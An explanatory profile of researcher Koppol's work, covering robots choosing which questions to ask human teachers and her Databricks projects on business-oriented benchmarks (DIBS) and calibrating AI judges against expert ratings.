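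Robots usually learned best when their reward function had the same form as the teacher's. In the harder version of the pizza task, asking only for demonstrations did at least as well as choosing among question types in eight of the nine pairings of teacher and robot reward functions. When both used target values, for example, the final score was 0.998 out of 1 with demonstrations alone and 0.926 with selection. Demonstrations are unusually informative in this task because a perfect teacher's demonstration is a finished pizza. Still, the result suggests that extra types of question may not help a system if one type is already good enough. Callaghan argues that designers should not rely only on demonstrations, because the person's effort and frustration also matter.

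He then recruited 11 people to teach the pizza and lander tasks, with ten questions in each session. Robots with either of the first two forms of reward function learned the pizza arrangements. In the lander task, the robot that learned only how much each feature matters improved quickly and then got worse. Callaghan suspects that people's answers to preference questions were hard to learn from. Another likely cause is that the robot had to choose from 2,200 stored landings, because generating new ones took minutes. Simulated sessions with the same stored landings also went worse.

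The participants taught two robots with different reward functions, and both robots chose which types of question to ask. The study didn't compare them with a robot limited to one type, so it doesn't show whether INQUIRE's approach helps real teachers.

### Later work on choosing questions

Koppol's doctoral thesis was *Interactive Machine Learning from Humans: Knowledge Sharing via Mutual Feedback* (2023). Other researchers have continued to work on how robots should choose their questions.

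A robot choosing what to ask can also consider how the answer will help with later tasks. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), a robot with a series of tasks can ask about a preference, ask someone to teach it a skill, do the task itself or leave it to a person. One of the methods tested weighs information gain against the burden of asking, much as INQUIRE does, but it values a new skill by how much it would raise the chance of completing all the remaining tasks safely. A slow demonstration could therefore be worthwhile on the first of 20 similar jobs but not on the last, a distinction INQUIRE cannot make.

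The range of possible answers has also grown. *Active reward learning and iterative trajectory improvement from comparative language feedback* (2025) responds to the limits of preference comparisons by letting people describe in words how one attempt should differ from another. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses changes to the robot's surroundings as corrections. INQUIRE could in principle include such feedback, but its designers would need to define the accepted and rejected trajectories for each answer. This is harder for a remark like "be a bit gentler with the glasses" than for a choice between two videos.

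A more basic objection is that the question that would teach a robot the most may be a poor one to ask a person. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) argues that people watching a robot may find such questions arbitrary and misleading, because they don't reveal what the robot has already learned. INQUIRE's score depends only on how much the answer is expected to teach the robot and on a fixed penalty for each type of question, so it can't distinguish a clear question from a confusing one of the same type.

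Robots may also stop asking questions if they can learn enough from data that people have already collected. Baraka and colleagues warn that enthusiasm for large AI models and datasets is pushing interactive robot learning aside. They argue that robots will still meet unfamiliar situations and need to adapt to individual users. A robot might learn from a large dataset how people usually put away dishes, but it would still have to find out how much a particular family cares about its heirloom china.

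## What has she worked on and argued at Databricks?

At Databricks, Koppol has worked on measuring whether AI systems can do the jobs businesses want them to do. Her first public project was a set of benchmarks, based on the argument that academic test scores poorly predict how well a model performs on a company's own tasks. Her second was Judge Builder, a tool for tasks with no single right answer, where a company's experts have to decide what counts as good. Most of the evidence for both comes from Databricks, which sells products for this kind of testing.

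### The Domain Intelligence Benchmark Suite

Koppol is first author of the post in which Databricks announced the Domain Intelligence Benchmark Suite (DIBS). The post probably dates from late 2024, since it covers models including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. She later discussed the suite in a podcast episode released on 24 April 2025, according to Radio and Podcast's *Benchmarking Domain Intelligence Data Brew Episode 45* (2025).

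Koppol and her seven co-authors use "domain intelligence" to mean the ability to work with a particular business's jargon, history, data and internal practices. They tested fourteen models on three types of task that Databricks' customers often need done. For example, if a customer emails a manufacturer about a faulty sensor, the manufacturer might want a model to copy the order number and the fault into a database, arrange a replacement, and use the product manual to answer the customer's question.

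| Task | What the model has to do | Business-oriented tests | Academic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to JSON | Turn ordinary text into labelled fields that other software can read | Text2JSON | None |
| Function calling | Select the right software function and supply its inputs | Two adapted versions of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | The original Berkeley test and Nexus |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Answer a question using documents found by a search system | DocsQA, ManufactQA and FinanceBench | Natural Questions |

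For the function-calling tests, Koppol and her co-authors made an academic benchmark more like business use. The original Berkeley test gives the model four functions to choose from, whereas a company's software may have hundreds or thousands. One adapted version therefore offers every function in the benchmark at once, and the other uses a search tool to narrow them down to ten.

### What the benchmark scores showed

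On Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, most of the models scored between 85 and 90 per cent. Differences that small are little help to a buyer choosing a model. On the three business-oriented retrieval tests, the highest average scores were lower and the averages were more spread out, which made it easier to tell the models apart.

Koppol and her co-authors think the most likely explanation is that developers had already trained their models on the academic material, which is public and several years old. They didn't test this, and some of the material in the business tests was public too. FinanceBench uses companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and DocsQA uses Databricks' public documentation. The business tests may simply have been harder. The post also compares one academic retrieval test, Natural Questions, with an average of three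 business ones, so peculiarities of that one test could explain part of the difference.

Text to JSON was difficult for every model. The best scored about 62 per cent, and most of the leading commercial models scored around 60. The researchers relied on written instructions alone. They did not test structured generation, which forces a model's output into the required format and could have prevented formatting errors, though not wrong information in a correctly formatted field.

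No model was best at everything. o1-preview was among the top scorers on five of the six business tests, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best at choosing from the ten functions. Only Google's two Gemini 1.5 models could take in the full list of functions, and both did better when the search tool narrowed it down, the smaller model by about 11 per cent and the larger by about 2.5 per cent. A company with a long list of functions might therefore gain more from a better search tool than from a model that can read the whole list.

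The post defines one of its measures inconsistently. To find out how well models use documents, the researchers asked them questions about product manuals with and without ten retrieved pages. The main text describes the result as a relative reduction in errors, but a figure caption defines it as the relative gain in accuracy. These formulas can rank models differently. If documents raise one model's accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent and another's from 40 to 75, the first has the larger relative gain in accuracy (200 per cent against 88), but the second has the larger relative reduction in errors (58 per cent against 50). The post puts o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead on this measure, but that ranking is hard to interpret without knowing which formula the researchers used.

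The scores are now out of date because developers have replaced all the leading models in the test. Databricks has continued to make the same argument with newer benchmarks. VentureBeat's *Databricks OfficeQA uncovers disconnect* reported that in December 2025 the best AI agents scored below 45 per cent on the company's test of realistic office work. In July 2026, Databricks (2026) published results from a coding benchmark based on its own multi-million-line codebase.

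### Judge Builder and the "Ouroboros problem"

A benchmark is simplest to run when each question has a known answer, but many business tasks, such as writing a helpful reply to an annoyed customer, don't have one. People can rate the replies, but not thousands of them a day, so companies use AI judges. In a talk, Koppol said the quality of generative AI is hard to measure because organisations don't know how to define it, and because human feedback, though still the best standard for subjective questions, is too expensive to use at scale.

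Judge Builder is meant to help with both. VentureBeat reported in November 2025 that Koppol led its development. It is one of three features that Databricks added to Agent Bricks, its product for building AI agents, according to BIIA's *Databricks adds customizable evaluation tools to boost AI agent accuracy*. SiliconANGLE's *How Databricks' Agent Bricks uses AI to judge AI* (2025) had described in June how Agent Bricks could already generate judges automatically. Judge Builder lets a company's experts shape them.

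Koppol told VentureBeat that AI judges create an "Ouroboros problem", named after the symbol of a snake eating its own tail. A company uses an AI judge to find out whether its AI system is good, but the judge is also an AI system, so the company needs to find out whether the judge is good too. Using another AI judge to check the first would repeat the problem.

Her answer is to measure how far a judge's ratings are from those of human experts. Suppose experts rate three replies 5, 2 and 4 out of 5. A judge that rates them 4, 2 and 5 is off by an average of 0.67 points. One that gives every reply a 5 is off by 1.33, so the company should prefer the first. (This average is only an illustration, and Judge Builder may use a different formula.) The comparison avoids circularity by relying on people, but it also makes the experts' ratings the standard, and experts often disagree.

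Jonathan Frankle, Databricks' chief AI scientist and a co-author of the DIBS post, makes a broader claim than Koppol's point about how to check a judge. In a talk published as Databricks' *Measure AI Quality*, he argues that companies are held back less by the intelligence of their models than by their inability to measure whether those models do what the companies want. He describes a customer that had to delay upgrading to a newer Claude model because the employee who checked its outputs by feel was on holiday.

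### How experts calibrate a judge

The first step is to split vague criteria into specific ones. Frankle gives the example of a medical chatbot that discusses people's test results. Its answers should be medically accurate, use the person's real data, and not give medical advice. With a separate judge for each requirement, developers can see which one the chatbot is failing. More judges mean more work, so joshuaberkowitz.us' *From Pilot to Production*, a summary of Databricks' guidance, recommends starting with legal requirements and failures that have already happened.

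Several experts (Frankle recommends at least three) then rate a small batch of answers and compare their ratings. If one gives an answer 3 out of 5 and another gives it 5, they discuss why and rewrite the guidelines to settle similar cases. They repeat this until their ratings are consistent. Small batches let them discover a misunderstanding after, say, ten answers instead of several hundred.

Finally, the team gives the guidelines to a language model and asks it to rate the same answers. Software can rewrite the model's instructions, keeping the versions that bring its ratings closer to the experts'. Frankle checks the model by treating it as a fourth rater. If agreement among all four is still high, the model is probably applying the guidelines much as the experts do.

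Databricks says 20 to 30 examples are often enough if they are hard cases that show where one rating ends and another begins. For the medical chatbot, an answer that tells someone to double their dose is clearly advice, so the judge learns little from it. "Many people with this result eat less salt" is more useful because experts could reasonably disagree about whether it is advice.

Other figures from the company are higher. Frankle suggests 50 to 100 examples. Databricks' documentation, *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, says that ten can give reasonable results but 50 to 100 give better ones. It also recommends that at least 30 per cent of the examples be poor or only fair, since a judge shown mostly good answers has little basis for assessing a bad one.

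The same basic method appears in *Build an expert judge*, a Google guide from Chrome for Developers, which tells developers to treat disagreements between experts as a sign that the guidelines need work. For Koppol, the method continues a theme from her doctorate, when she found that the format of a question affects how much effort people put into answering it. With Judge Builder, busy specialists work on a few carefully chosen examples in short sessions.

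### What a reliability of 0.6 means

VentureBeat reported that companies using this approach reach inter-rater reliability scores as high as 0.6, compared with a typical 0.3 from outside annotation services. Such scores usually correct for chance agreement as follows:

Reliability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts label each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and use each label half the time. They would agree on 50 per cent of answers by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent, their reliability is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. If they agree on 65 per cent, it is 0.3. In this example, the reported improvement would mean that disagreements fell from 35 to 20 in every 100 answers.

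VentureBeat did not name the statistic behind the two scores. Frankle says his team tends to use measures developed by Klaus Krippendorff, which can handle several raters and can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. Databricks uses Cohen's kappa to track the accuracy of its own judges, according to its *LLM-based scorers*. Kappa is designed for two raters and, in its basic form, treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's measures and kappa could therefore produce different scores for the same ratings.

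The comparison also favours Databricks. It sets one group's best results against another's typical results, and the two groups may have rated different kinds of material. Employees who have discussed the criteria together should agree more than strangers who have only read them. If the employees rate the same answers again after the discussion, some of the improvement will come from remembering what they decided. A fairer test would have both groups rate new answers of the same kind, using the same final guidelines.

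Agreement between experts isn't always the right goal, either. In the highlighting study by CH-Wang and colleagues, people's marks were useful even though they rarely matched. If one doctor objects to a chatbot's tone and another to a missing warning, a discussion that brings them to the same score could hide one of the objections.

### Independent evidence on AI judges

AI judges can match people very closely when answers are easy to check. *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade answers to questions about past conversations. On 100 answers, its grades differed from the majority view of three people only once. The correct answer in that case was that the conversation had not mentioned baking egg tarts. The model being tested had answered "0 times", which the people accepted and the judge marked wrong. Kappa was 0.98, far above the 0.6 that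 VentureBeat reported for companies' experts, but these graders had a correct answer to compare against.

Results on ordinary cases can hide weaknesses on difficult ones. For *MemCalib* (2026), a person and an AI judge rated how strongly responses relied on stored information, using a three-level scale. On 150 randomly chosen items they agreed 145 times, or 97 per cent, with a kappa of 0.87. But the person had put 127 of those items in the lowest level, so even a judge that gave every item the lowest rating would have agreed 85 per cent of the time. On a second set of 150 items, with more rare and borderline cases, the person and the AI judge disagreed 26 times about the boundary between the upper two levels alone. This supports Databricks' advice to calibrate on hard cases, and it also means that a company should measure its judge on random and hard cases separately.

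Judges can also reward answers for the wrong reasons. Liu, Zaharia and Datta of Databricks warn in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge with Grading Notes* that judges without specialist knowledge may prefer answers that sound fluent. DataRobot, a competitor, describes a similar fault in *Judging judges*. An AI system gave a plausible explanation for why it had found no data, and the judge gave it full marks. The company says this flaw skewed its results by 10 to 20 per cent. Comparing judges with experts should expose such errors if the examples include fluent wrong answers and the experts catch them. But an expert in a hurry might also be fooled, and the judge would then learn to repeat the mistake.

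*Can we trust AI to judge*, from the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, describes two research projects, one on tools that help people define better criteria and one on how and when bias enters AI judges' decisions.

Small calibration sets also make it hard to measure a judge's reliability precisely. If a judge matches the experts on 24 of 30 new examples, its measured agreement is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 90. With chance agreement at 50 per cent, that corresponds to a reliability between about 0.25 and 0.81, a range that includes both of the scores VentureBeat reported. Thirty examples may be enough to improve a judge's instructions, but testing the judge on those same examples would be even less reliable than testing it on new ones, because the software has already selected the wording that fits them.

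Databricks' most specific claim, made in its documentation, is that calibration improves judges' agreement with people by 30 to 50 per cent. The documentation does not describe the data behind the figure. If the increase is relative, a judge that matched people on 60 per cent of answers would rise to between 78 and 90 per cent. The documentation's sample code for checking a judge counts matching ratings without correcting for matches that would occur by chance. Galileo, another company in the field, advises customers in *How To Calibrate LLM Judges In Production* to treat the corrected figure as the main one, because raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is.
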